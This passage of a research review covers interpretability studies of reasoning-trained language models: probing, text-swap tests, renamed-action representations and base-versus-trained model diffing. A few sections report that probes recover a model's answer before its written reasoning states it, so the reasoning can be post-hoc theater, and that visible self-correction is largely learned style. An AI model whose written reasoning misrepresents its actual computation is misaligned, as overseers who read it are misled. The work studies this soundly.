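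The contrast held in Meta's Llama 3.1-8B family, where the best gains on the easiest true-false Zebra puzzles were 1.85 points for probing and 46.35 for generation. It was weaker in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, which gained 5.90 points for probing and 12.20 for generation on the same puzzles, a ratio of 0.48.

### Readings taken as the model writes

Zhang and colleagues split each response at its line breaks, gave the model the problem with progressively more of the reasoning, and applied the V-probe at the end of each partial response. On the harder Zebra and MATH tasks, representation quality rose as the reasoning got longer. The two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved most and ended with the highest quality. On HaluEval, quality stayed roughly level.

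On MuseD, where the probe was already close to perfect at the start, quality fell, most of all in the strongest reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues call reasoning a double-edged sword for this reason. A more mundane explanation is that the probe may rely partly on words such as "not" in the premises, and a long discussion full of the same words would make that clue harder to use.

Because of memory limits, the researchers cut off every context at 5,120 tokens, although the models could write up to 32,768. The "final" reading of a long response can therefore come from before the model has finished, which probably understates the final quality of the models that write the most.

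They also tested whether the probe's output predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) when problems are ranked by the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. "Instruct" is the model with ordinary instruction training, and "distilled" is one of the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Hardest true-false questions | Instruct, before writing | Instruct, after | Distilled, before writing | Distilled, after |
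|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuseD | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Zebra | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| MATH | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

A probe can tell very little about whether the answer will be right from the model's internal state before it writes out its reasoning, but it can usually tell a lot from the state afterward. The distilled model's 0.62 on Zebra puzzles is an exception, possibly because its reasoning often runs past the 5,120-token cutoff, which would leave the probe with an unfinished solution.

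The first and last readings were also only weakly correlated. On the hardest true-false Zebra puzzles, the correlation was 0.30 for Instruct and 0.29 for the distilled model, so the first reading accounts for about 9% of the variation in the last (0.30² = 0.09). On true-false MATH questions, the correlation was 0.29 for Instruct and 0.05 for the distilled model. Zhang and colleagues describe the change as a fundamental reshaping of the representations.

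These correlations are weak evidence for that conclusion. A probe that is right about 60% of the time produces probabilities that are mostly noise, which would correlate poorly with any later reading even if the model had kept and built on its first state. On MuseD, nearly all the first readings are right, so there is little variation to correlate with later readings.

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) partly contrasts with the idea that most of the change depends on writing more. It compared the base version of Qwen3-4B with the trained version, first with the trained version's extended "thinking" mode off and then with it on. A measure of variation in the hidden states was higher in the trained version with thinking off than in the base version, and higher still with thinking on. The first of these steps made responses only slightly longer,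 so training can apparently change how the states move through a response of similar length. More movement doesn't necessarily mean a better state, though, and the accuracy gains that accompanied it could have other causes.

### Swapping the reasoning text

A longer response gives the model more content to draw on and more positions at which to compute. To separate these effects from the effect of changed weights, Zhang and colleagues kept the Instruct model fixed and replaced the reasoning it read before the probe's question.

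| Text in place of the model's own reasoning | Result for the Instruct model |
|---|---|
| A row of dots of the same length | No improvement |
| The problem repeated up to five times | No improvement |
| Reasoning about an unrelated decryption problem, of the same length | No improvement |
| The base model's reasoning | Quality closer to the base model's than to Instruct's usual level |
| The distilled model's reasoning | Quality closer to the distilled model's than to Instruct's usual level |

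In a related test, reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 also improved the representations of the base model, which had no reasoning training. Extra positions alone therefore did not help, and models at different stages of training reached similar states when they read the same text. This evidence suggests that training matters mostly because it changes what a model writes, and much less because it changes how the model represents text.

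The maze models that succeeded with swapped A\* traces had trained on mismatched traces from the start, so their success doesn't contradict the failure of the dots. Transformers can learn to compute over meaningless filler on some tasks, but ordinary language models have had no reason to learn this.

A major limitation of the swaps is that they don't rule out copying. Good reasoning usually states the answer somewhere. If DeepSeek-R1 has written that Alice lives in house 1, a model that reads this text only needs to find that sentence when probed about Alice. Copying would produce every row of the table, including the similarity between models that read the same text. The experiment shows that relevant content matters, but it may matter only because it contains the answer.

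Researchers could check this by cutting each text just before the answer is first stated and seeing whether the advantage remains, or by comparing the probe with a text-only baseline. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues call meaning the "key" driver of the change. They used "dominant" in the February preprint, and the softer word fits the evidence better.

### Easy questions and the place of the reading

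On easier tasks, a probe can predict a model's answer before the model starts writing out its reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed five models at the last token before their reasoning to predict the answer each would go on to give, whether or not it was right. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Zhang and colleagues also used. For that model, the AUROC was 1.000 for spotting anachronisms, 0.998 for judging social behaviour and 0.961 for judging whether statements about sport were plausible, but 0.778 for logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy on logical deduction from 78.4% to 88.6%, so the model probably works out more of the answer in the text on that task.

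Asking a model to reason can improve its accuracy even when a probe can predict its final answer before the reasoning starts. On anachronisms, this model's accuracy also rose with reasoning, from 75.2% to 87.0%, although the probe's early predictions were perfect. The prompt that asks for reasoning may itself put the model in a better state than the prompt that asks for only an answer.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models along the probe's direction, which changed their answers more often than equally large vectors at right angles to it did. In one example, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from this. The direction clearly affects the answer, but the researchers added the vector at every token of the reasoning, so the experiment can't show that the state before the first word is enough to determine the answer.

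Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar split in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They compared a probe with a separate language model used to detect when the written reasoning indicated an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test of mostly factual knowledge, the probe could detect the answer almost from the beginning, long before the text indicated it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both methods improved gradually as the reasoning progressed.

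Boppana and colleagues measured how fast each method's accuracy rose through the reasoning, then took the difference between the two rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the factual questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions that model's text and internal state didn't advance at the same rate.

These results depended on the type of probe. Linear probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance at every layer and position. The successful probes were attention probes, which take a weighted average of the activations at all the tokens so far and learn how much weight to give each one.

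The V-probe also reads a single vector, but it should avoid the failure of the single-token probes because its markers come after the reasoning, and attention can bring them information from earlier positions. Its reliance on the final layer is more worrying. That layer prepares the next token, and may no longer carry in a readable form some of the information that a middle layer holds. If reasoning training improved only what the middle layers hold, the V-probe could miss it.

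The answer format matters too. A probe can only assign labels from a fixed set, so Zhang and colleagues turned the open problems in MATH into questions about whether a suggested answer is right. One such question might be whether 7 is the value of 2x² + 3x + 4 when x = −2 (the correct value is 6). Recognising a wrong answer can be easier than finding the right one, particularly if wrong answers share some telltale feature. In HaluEval, the researchers found that the true answers were short and the false ones were long sentences, so they rewrote the false answers to remove this difference. The false answers in MATH were generated by a set of rules. Running the probe on those answers without the problems would show whether the rules left a similar clue.

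### How far through the trace

A model's internal state can also change simply because the response is getting longer. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided reasoning traces into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to tell which part a token came from. The probes for three small reasoning models were right about 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Probes in the middle layers were the most accurate.

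A probe could estimate a model's progress fairly well from token position alone, even if the model represents little about its progress. If most traces on a set of problems run to about 5,000 tokens, for example, the 4,500th token is probably near the end. The probes for one model fell to about 13% on traces longer than any in their training data. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that the signal may reflect token position and expected length more than progress towards a solution.

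### The changing meaning of renamed actions

Probing for an answer can't show how a model comes to understand the problem. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, looked at this in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, using a planning puzzle called BlocksWorld. The model must rearrange stacks of blocks with four actions. In Mystery BlocksWorld the rules are the same, but unrelated words replace the names of the actions and of the facts about the blocks. Kharlapenko and colleagues used 300 puzzles and 15 sets of names. These are three of them, with QwQ's accuracy:

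| Ordinary name | Set 1 | Set 10 | Set 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up | attack | plant | whisper |
| put down | succumb | harvest | banish |
| stack | overcome | nurture | entangle |
| unstack | feast | prune | unmask |
| **Accuracy: 96%** | **33%** | **5%** | **48%** |

The gardening words in set 10 have a sensible order that differs from the puzzle's, which may be why the model did so badly with them. With the random strings in set 3, the model identified the puzzle as BlocksWorld, translated the strings back and scored 65%, which suggests that its training data included some version of the disguised puzzle. The researchers left set 3 out of their analysis of representations.

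To track the meaning of "attack", the researchers averaged the model's activations wherever the word appeared in a short stretch of reasoning, then subtracted the average for all four actions. The resulting vector represents what distinguishes "attack" from the other three. They compared it with the vectors for "plant", "whisper" and the other words that stand for "pick up". These vectors should become more alike if the model is learning what the action does.

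In BlocksWorld puzzles where the words did not keep their usual meanings, the model's internal vectors for the actions changed over roughly the first 7,000 tokens of reasoning. The change then levelled off, at about the point when the model moved from examining single actions to building them into plans. In ordinary BlocksWorld puzzles, where the words keep their usual meanings, the action vectors began with almost no similarity to these later vectors and grew more like them as the reasoning went on.

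Kharlapenko and colleagues also report that vectors for different actions became increasingly opposed, and say that the model actively tells the actions apart. Part of this opposition follows from the subtraction, which makes the four vectors in each set add up to zero. If the vectors in a set are of equal length, then as one vector's similarity with the average vector for its own action rises, its average similarity with the other three must fall. For example, if the first similarity is 0.6, the other three must average −0.2.

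The researchers gave QwQ and its base model the same traces, all written by QwQ. The base model's vectors changed in much the same way, only slightly more slowly. So reasoning training doesn't seem to have created this ability, but it did produce a model that writes enough text to use it. Zhang and colleagues' swap tests, in which DeepSeek-R1's text improved the base model's state, suggest much the same thing.

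### Injecting the later meaning early

To find out whether the model uses these vectors, Kharlapenko and colleagues took them from correct solutions, 7,000 tokens into the reasoning, and added them to new attempts at tokens 1,500 to 2,500. Wherever an action or fact appeared, they mixed the two vectors and restored the original length:

new activation = (2/3 × old activation + 1/3 × later vector), rescaled

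In two dimensions, an old activation of (3, 0) and a later vector of (0, 3) would mix to (2, 1), and rescaling to a length of 3 would give about (2.7, 1.3). The injected vector shifts the meaning without wiping out what was there. These are the average changes in accuracy over 14 sets of names, with about 100 puzzles in each:

| Injected vectors | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| From the same set of names | +1.57 points (p = 0.042) | +0.57 points (p = 0.274) |
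| Averaged over all sets | +1.79 points (p = 0.044) | +1.43 points (p = 0.021) |
| Random | −0.36 points (p = 0.627) | not reported |

The largest gain for set 1 was 11 points, but that is the best of four layers for one of the most responsive sets, and the averages are much smaller. The researchers tested the two kinds of meaningful vector at four layers each. A standard correction for these eight tests would require a p-value of about 0.006, and none of the results is that low. All eight changes were positive, so there may well be a real but small effect.

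It is less certain whether the effect comes from the meaning of each action. In an exploratory test on fewer sets, the researchers gave each action another action's vector. This lowered accuracy in the middle layers, as expected if the meanings matter. But from layer 30 onwards, it raised accuracy about as much as the correct vectors did. Random vectors also helped in the first ten layers, perhaps by weakening the ordinary meanings of words such as "attack".

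Two other experiments further support the meanings. When the researchers replaced each action's activations with an average over all the sets of names, the model did better with correctly matched averages than with shuffled ones. Subtracting the learned vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones, with a standard error of about 1 point.

A model can form the right representation and still fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues gave four instruction-tuned models long sequences of unrelated words, generated by walking across a hidden grid or line of those words. The models' vectors for the words came to mirror the layout. The models then saw examples of a simple rule, such as "move two squares down", and had to apply it to a new word. Accuracy was only about 40% on the smallest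 grid and generally lower elsewhere. Some models scored above 75% on the smallest grid when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

QwQ's base model could also have vectors that adapt to the new names but do little to improve its plans. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried injecting the later vectors into the base model and saw no noticeable improvement, but the model broke down on such long contexts, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could use them. A fairer test would use a disguised puzzle that a base model can work through in a few hundred tokens.

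## What differs between a base model and its reasoning-trained version

When QwQ-32B and its base model read the same reasoning text, their vectors for renamed actions changed in similar ways. Reasoning training may therefore teach a model when to use abilities it already has, instead of giving it new ones. Yue and colleagues used pass@k curves to reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, but those curves only count right answers. Model diffing, which compares the internals of two related models, can test the idea more directly.

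### Rebuilding the trained model from its base

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce a trained model's performance by adding a few parts to its base model, a method they call constructive model diffing. They divide what training might add into mechanisms, such as carrying out a calculation or breaking a problem into steps, and heuristics for when to use each mechanism. If a base model performs almost as well as the trained one once something else decides when to use each mechanism, it probably had most of the mechanisms already. The paper changed a great deal between its 2025 preprint and its 2026 ICML version. The results below are from the 2026 version unless stated otherwise.

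The researchers first sorted the trained models' reasoning into categories. They collected reasoning on 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, and averaged the activations over each of about 430,000 sentences. They then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on these averages. SAEs usually have far more features than the representation has entries, but these had between 5 and 50, with at most three active for any sentence. This forced each SAE to sort the sentences into a few broad groups, which another language model then named.

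The ten categories for the smallest model include "algebraic manipulation steps", "answer declarations" and "legal findings and conclusions", so they reflect subject matter as well as kinds of reasoning. They are fairly stable, at least in the one SAE that the researchers retrained from five random starts. On average, 93% of the features in one run had a close match in another.

Next came the steering vectors. The researchers gave the base model text that the trained model had written, and found the positions where the base model's favourite next token differed from the one in the text. The SAE assigned each of these positions to a category. For every category, they trained one vector and a small network that sets its strength:

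new activation = old activation + strength × vector for the category

Training adjusted both so that the base model became more likely to produce the trained model's token. The base model's own weights stayed fixed.

In what Venhoff and colleagues call a hybrid model, the base model generates every token of the answer to a new question while the trained model processes the same text. Where both models predict the same next token, the base model continues unaided. Where they differ, the SAE assigns the trained model's activations to a category, and the matching vector steers the base model. The trained model therefore determines only where to intervene and which vector to use.

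In one example, Qwen2.5-32B had to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x from 0 to 1. Without steering, it got the answer wrong. With steering on about 12% of tokens, it first gave a maximum of 1, rejected that as too low, and then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer of 17.

The main result is the share of the trained model's improvement that the hybrid reproduces:

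gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (trained − base)

If the base model scores 40%, the trained model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid recovers 30 of the 40 points gained by training, or 75%. The figure is negative when steering makes the base model worse, and above 100% when the hybrid scores higher than the trained model.

### Results for nine pairs of models

Four of the trained models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Another four are from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) project, which applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model. QwQ-32B was trained by imitation, then by reinforcement learning. The last test set in this table is a separate sample of 1,000 problems from MATH, which is also the source of MATH-500.

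| Trained model | Base model | MATH-500 score: base, hybrid, trained | Gap recovered: GSM8K | Gap recovered: MATH-500 | Gap recovered: other MATH | Tokens steered on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 66.5, 68.1, 93.4 | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.3, 33.1, 94.0 | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 63.4, 69.5, 97.0 | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 12.9% |
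| R1-Distill-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 61.0, 66.4, 97.5 | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 23.4% |
| ORZ-0.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.3, 36.2, 36.6 | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.1, 55.2, 58.6 | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 4.9% |
| ORZ-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9, 75.7, 87.6 | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 61.1, 81.8, 95.8 | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 12.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 60.9, 66.3, 98.3 | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

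The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average for the models trained by reinforcement learning. For the distilled models, the values in the table average 8%, or 11% if QwQ is included. Over all three test sets, the hybrids steered 5–12% of tokens for the reinforcement-learning models and 12–24% for the distilled ones.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation also changes the mechanisms. The plain-language summary of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* goes further, saying that distilled models learned "genuinely new skills" by imitation. In the 2025 preprint, the researchers had concluded that distilled models also mostly learn when to use existing mechanisms.

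Recovery was higher for the two larger distilled models than for the two smaller ones. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models already have more of the teacher's mechanisms. The pattern could have other causes, since one of the smaller base models specialises in mathematics and the other is from the Llama family.

For the models trained by reinforcement learning, size had the opposite effect on the harder problems. On the two MATH sets, the hybrids recovered 83–107% of the gap for the two smaller models but only 49–60% for the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which leaves roughly half of the larger models' improvement unexplained. The smallest model had improved by just 9 points on MATH-500, so there was little to recover.

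### What the trained model contributes

The researchers tested the parts of the hybrid on the 1.5B and 32B ORZ models and found that both the learned vectors and their placement matter. The complete version recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing a random category at each position cut this to 20–28%. Steering at random positions recovered −8% of the gap for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones of the same length made both hybrids worse than their base models.

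The placement of steering may supply more than timing. Suppose the base model is about to write 7 × 8 = 54, while the trained model would write 56. This disagreement triggers steering, which may push the base model towards 56. The hybrid would then benefit from the trained model's arithmetic as well as its timing of calculations.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering so few tokens can't convey enough information to produce correct answers. But each choice among 15 categories can convey up to 3.9 bits, so 20 steered tokens could convey up to 78 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10. The vectors probably don't encode answers, since many problems share each vector, but sparse steering still doesn't rule out a large contribution from the trained model. A useful control would block the base model's most likely token at the same positions without adding a vector. If this recovered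 much of the gap, the hybrid's success would depend less on the mechanisms the vectors are supposed to activate.

### How fair the comparison is

The share of the gap recovered depends partly on the size of the gap. On MATH-500, the hybrid for ORZ-0.5B gained 8.9 points and recovered 95% of its gap, while the hybrid for R1-Distill-14B gained 6.1 points and recovered only 18%. The fairest comparison uses Qwen2.5-32B, which was the base model for three pairs. These are the gains in percentage points from steering it:

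| Source of the vectors and timing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | 26.0 | 20.7 | 14.9 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 9.0 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.2 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

The three trained models share a base model and have similar scores, so neither factor explains the contrast. But their training differed in more than method, since the distilled model learned from a much larger teacher and the two sets of training problems were different.

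The starting scores are a bigger concern. The base model and the hybrid received only the question, while the trained models were also told to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues left out this instruction so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors and not from the prompt. But steering may then partly do what an instruction could have done. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6% on GSM8K in the 2025 preprint but about 69% in the 2026 version. The weights are the same, so the 23-point difference must come from how the researchers ran the test.

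The ORZ-32B hybrid's 95.5% is 26 points above the later baseline but only 3 points above the earlier one. The distilled model's hybrid reached 78.4%, well below what the base model had achieved alone, so its poor recovery on GSM8K doesn't show that the base model lacked the necessary mechanisms. The vectors may have failed to activate them, and Venhoff and colleagues accept that limitations in how they trained the vectors could explain the low figures.

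The hybrid for R1-Distill-14B supports the same conclusion. On MATH-500, 82% of its steered tokens were in the category for restating the problem, and another 17% were in a category for phrases about the model's own thinking. Restating a problem is unlikely to be the main skill the distilled model gained.

Results also varied between training runs, so the researchers trained three sets of vectors for each pair and kept the one that worked best on 788 questions separate from the benchmark problems. The 76% figure therefore comes from the best of three attempts, and a typical attempt would probably recover less.

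### A few decisive predictions

The hybrids for the ORZ models needed steering on few tokens. Other researchers have found directly that reinforcement learning changes few predictions. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR. One used SimpleRL, which keeps the model close to its base, and the other used DAPO, which allows larger changes. The researchers had both members of each pair process the trained model's answers to AIME 2024 problems, and compared their next-token probabilities at every position using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

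divergence = ½ KL(base, average) + ½ KL(trained, average)

Here "average" is the mean of the two models' probabilities, and KL(p, q) is the sum of p × ln(p / q) over all tokens. The divergence is 0 when the two models' probabilities are identical and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the trained model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.13. Meng and colleagues counted anything above 0.1 as high.

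The divergence between the base and trained models' token probabilities was close to zero at over 83% of positions for the DAPO model and over 98% for the SimpleRL model. Some of this agreement is expected, because much of any text is easy to predict. The researchers also removed the unlikely tokens that the models' sampling settings exclude before comparing the probabilities, which makes confident predictions look more alike. But supervised training on the same base model produced many more positions with a high divergence, so not all further training changes a model so sparsely.

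RLVR seems mostly to reorder tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At positions with high divergence between the two models, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of the DAPO model's most likely tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model.

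To find out whether the changed predictions matter, Meng and colleagues let one model write and took a token from the other wherever the divergence was high. They limited the number of replacements and recorded how many were needed to gain or lose the benefit of training. These are the results on AIME 2024, leaving out replacements that produced the same token:

| Replacement | Tokens replaced per answer | Accuracy without replacement | Accuracy with replacement |
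|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens into the base model's answer | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base tokens into the SimpleRL model's answer | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO tokens into the base model's answer | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base tokens into the DAPO model's answer | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

A small share of tokens can therefore account for almost all of the improvement. But as in the hybrid experiment, the trained model helped determine where to intervene, and here it also supplied the tokens. The experiment shows that the base model can continue successfully after good choices, not that it could make those choices by itself.

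An answer can also be very improbable even when each of its tokens is plausible. If the base model gave each of 38 necessary choices a probability of one-third, it would make all 38 less than once in 10¹⁸ attempts. In practice, many of the choices can't be necessary, because base models solve a lot of these problems given enough attempts. The example still shows how small changes at each token can produce a large change over a whole solution.

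Divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. A fall in a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.1 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 can have the same divergence. In *Beyond Magnitude*, Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used the signed change in log-probability, which is −1.39 for the fall and +1.39 for the rise. In their replacement experiments, this measure identified the decisive tokens better than divergence did. Pushing the model's probabilities further in the direction training had moved them also improved accuracy without more training, which suggests the original training had not reached the best ordering.

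### How the models arrange text internally

A model's internal layers could change a lot even if its predictions change little. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes, starting with a practical test. An embedding model gives each text a single vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. Developers often build one by training a language model further. Chan and colleagues did this with four language models and their RLVR-trained versions, using the same training for each. Within each pair, average scores on three groups of benchmarks differed by less than 0.7 points.

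This is weak evidence that the original models were similar internally, because the further training used 1.6 million examples and could have removed differences. The researchers' measurements suggest that it partly did. They also compared the language models directly, which is more informative. They ran the same reasoning text through both models in each pair and recorded the activations for every token at every layer.

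One measure, neighbour overlap, shows whether tokens keep the same neighbours in both models. For each token, the researchers listed the five other tokens with the most similar vectors in each model. They divided the number of tokens that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one. If the lists share three tokens, they contain seven different tokens in total, so the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43.

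The average overlap in nearby tokens was 0.052 between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its distilled version, R1-Distill-1.5B. It was 0.455 between R1-Distill-1.5B and ProRL, a version given unusually long reinforcement learning. Distillation seems to have rearranged the nearby tokens much more than reinforcement learning did. But the second comparison starts from a model that could already reason at length, so it doesn't show what the same reinforcement learning would have done to the original base model.

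Chan and colleagues also compared the models' individual dimensions. They found the rotation (allowing reflections) that best maps one model's vectors onto the other's, then scored how close it comes to pairing dimensions one to one. The score is 1 if each dimension in one model corresponds to exactly one in the other, and 0 if each is spread evenly over all of them. They ran this comparison on reasoning text and material from MMLU-Pro.

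| Starting model | Further training | Score on reasoning text | Score on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SimpleRL | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SimpleRL | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | PSR, an RLVR method | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| R1-Distill-7B | DAPO | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning on chat | 0.63 | 0.99 |
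| Qwen3-4B | DAPO | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | ProRL | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Most of the models trained by reinforcement learning stayed much closer to their starting point than the distilled model did. This fits the small gains Zhang and colleagues found when they probed models that had not yet written anything. The exception is ProRL, which scored 0.16 on reasoning text, close to the distilled model's 0.11. That score doesn't fit Chan and colleagues' description of this mapping as nearly one-to-one.

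A rotation can produce a low score by mixing all the dimensions while leaving the distances between tokens unchanged, so a low score does not prove that the model has a new mechanism. On the neighbour measure, which ignores rotations, ProRL was still far closer to its starting model than the distilled model was to its own. But ProRL's developers also report that it solves problems its starting model never solved. The amount of training may therefore matter as well as the method, and short runs of reinforcement learning may preserve a model's internal arrangement partly because they are short.

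### Inside a distilled model

Distillation could have rearranged the vectors by adding new reasoning methods, new knowledge or a new style of writing. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, examined what it added to one model. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made from it by distillation. In each of the 28 layers, they trained a small network to supply the difference between the two models' feed-forward blocks:

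trained feed-forward output ≈ base feed-forward output + adapter output

Each adapter is a transcoder with 8,192 features, very few of which are active at once. Each feature represents a change in the feed-forward computation, whereas crosscoders, which other researchers have used to study tool use, learn features for both models together. To test the adapters, Hu and colleagues replaced the distilled model's feed-forward blocks with the base model's and added the adapters. They kept the distilled model's attention blocks and embeddings.

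On text written by the distilled model, the base model's most likely next token differed from the distilled model's at 39.2% of positions. Combining the base model's feed-forward blocks with the rest of the distilled model lowered this to 28.5%, and adding adapters lowered it to between 9.2% and 13.6%. The adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained from distillation and made answers about as long as the distilled model's. Without adapters, the combined model wrote short answers and showed little of the new reasoning style, so changes to attention were not enough to produce that style, though they may still be necessary.

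Hu and colleagues then had a language model classify 7,000 of the features based on the text that activates them. About 48% resembled features found in any language model, such as those for punctuation, and 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6% seemed specific to reasoning. They suggest that distillation may have added more domain knowledge than reasoning mechanisms.

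The researchers acknowledge that this reading is tentative. A feature that responds to algebra could carry out a step of reasoning, and a few features could matter more than thousands of others. The researchers also trained the adapters on solutions to reasoning problems, which probably made technical features more likely.

### Where the word "wait" comes from

The adapters made hesitation, a conspicuous behavior of distilled models, easier to explain. On one AIME problem, the model with adapters correctly found the two possible number bases, 21 and 49, and their sum, 70, but its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced this prediction to features that promote hesitation words and features that respond to fixed parts of the prompt, such as the marker that opens the reasoning. They found no meaningful influence from the answer 70, and no features that checked it or represented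 doubt.

They identified 5,623 features of these two kinds, about 2.4% of the total. Removing them cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and shortened answers by more than half. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025, a difference of about two problems. Adding only these features to the combined model without adapters raised its rate of "wait" from near zero to 8.2 per 1,000 tokens. Modifying 50,000 random features had less effect than modifying these.

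Much of this model's visible self-correction seems to be a learned style with little effect on the answer. The hesitation features depended mainly on information from the base model and hardly at all on other adapter features. Distillation had connected existing information to a new output, which is closer to reusing a mechanism than to adding a complete new one.

The token limit may have affected the hybrid experiment. Venhoff and colleagues limited every model to 2,048 tokens, but Hu and colleagues' distilled model used about 4,000 tokens per answer on MATH-500. Venhoff and colleagues also trained the vectors on answers of at most 2,048 tokens, so the vectors may have captured mainly the opening of the distilled models' reasoning. A hybrid that began to reason at length could also have reached the limit before finishing its answer. However, the distilled models still scored 93–98% on MATH-500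 under this limit, which is puzzling.

### Whether reinforcement learning selects and distillation installs

In these comparisons, reinforcement learning usually changes a model less than distillation does. Meng and colleagues found that it altered fewer predictions, and Chan and colleagues found that it better preserved the model's internal arrangement. These findings, along with the much larger gains from steering with ORZ-32B, are good evidence that moderate amounts of reinforcement learning mostly make better use of what the base model can already do. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and Qwen models, and ProRL suggests that longer training may have a larger effect.

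Selecting the right option at 280 points in an answer is a large part of solving a problem, even if every option was available before training. Both the hybrid and the token replacements depend on a trained model that has learned where the base model should choose differently.

The idea that distillation installs new reasoning mechanisms has much less support. Distilled models change more, but a model can change a lot by adopting its teacher's style or gaining knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that text written by DeepSeek-R1 improved a base model's internal state without any training. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that brought out reasoning by training on only 1,000 examples, which seems too few to build many new mechanisms. The low recovery of the distilled hybrids is ambiguous because the method failed to bring out even abilities the base model had shown in other tests.

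A more decisive experiment would remove the difference between the teachers. ORZ-32B was trained from Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning. Researchers could train the same base model to imitate ORZ-32B's answers, then build a hybrid from the imitator. If recovery stayed near ORZ-32B's level, distillation's low recovery would probably come from DeepSeek-R1's unfamiliar way of reasoning. If it fell to R1-Distill-32B's level, imitation itself would be the more likely cause.

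## Models trained to use a search engine or other tools

A question about who held an office or when someone was born may depend on a fact the model never learned, whereas a mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it. Developers therefore train some models to look facts up with a search engine. This is unrelated to training on the recorded steps of a search algorithm such as A\*. Jin and colleagues introduced Search-R1, a widely used version of search-engine training, in 2025.

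### The Search-R1 loop

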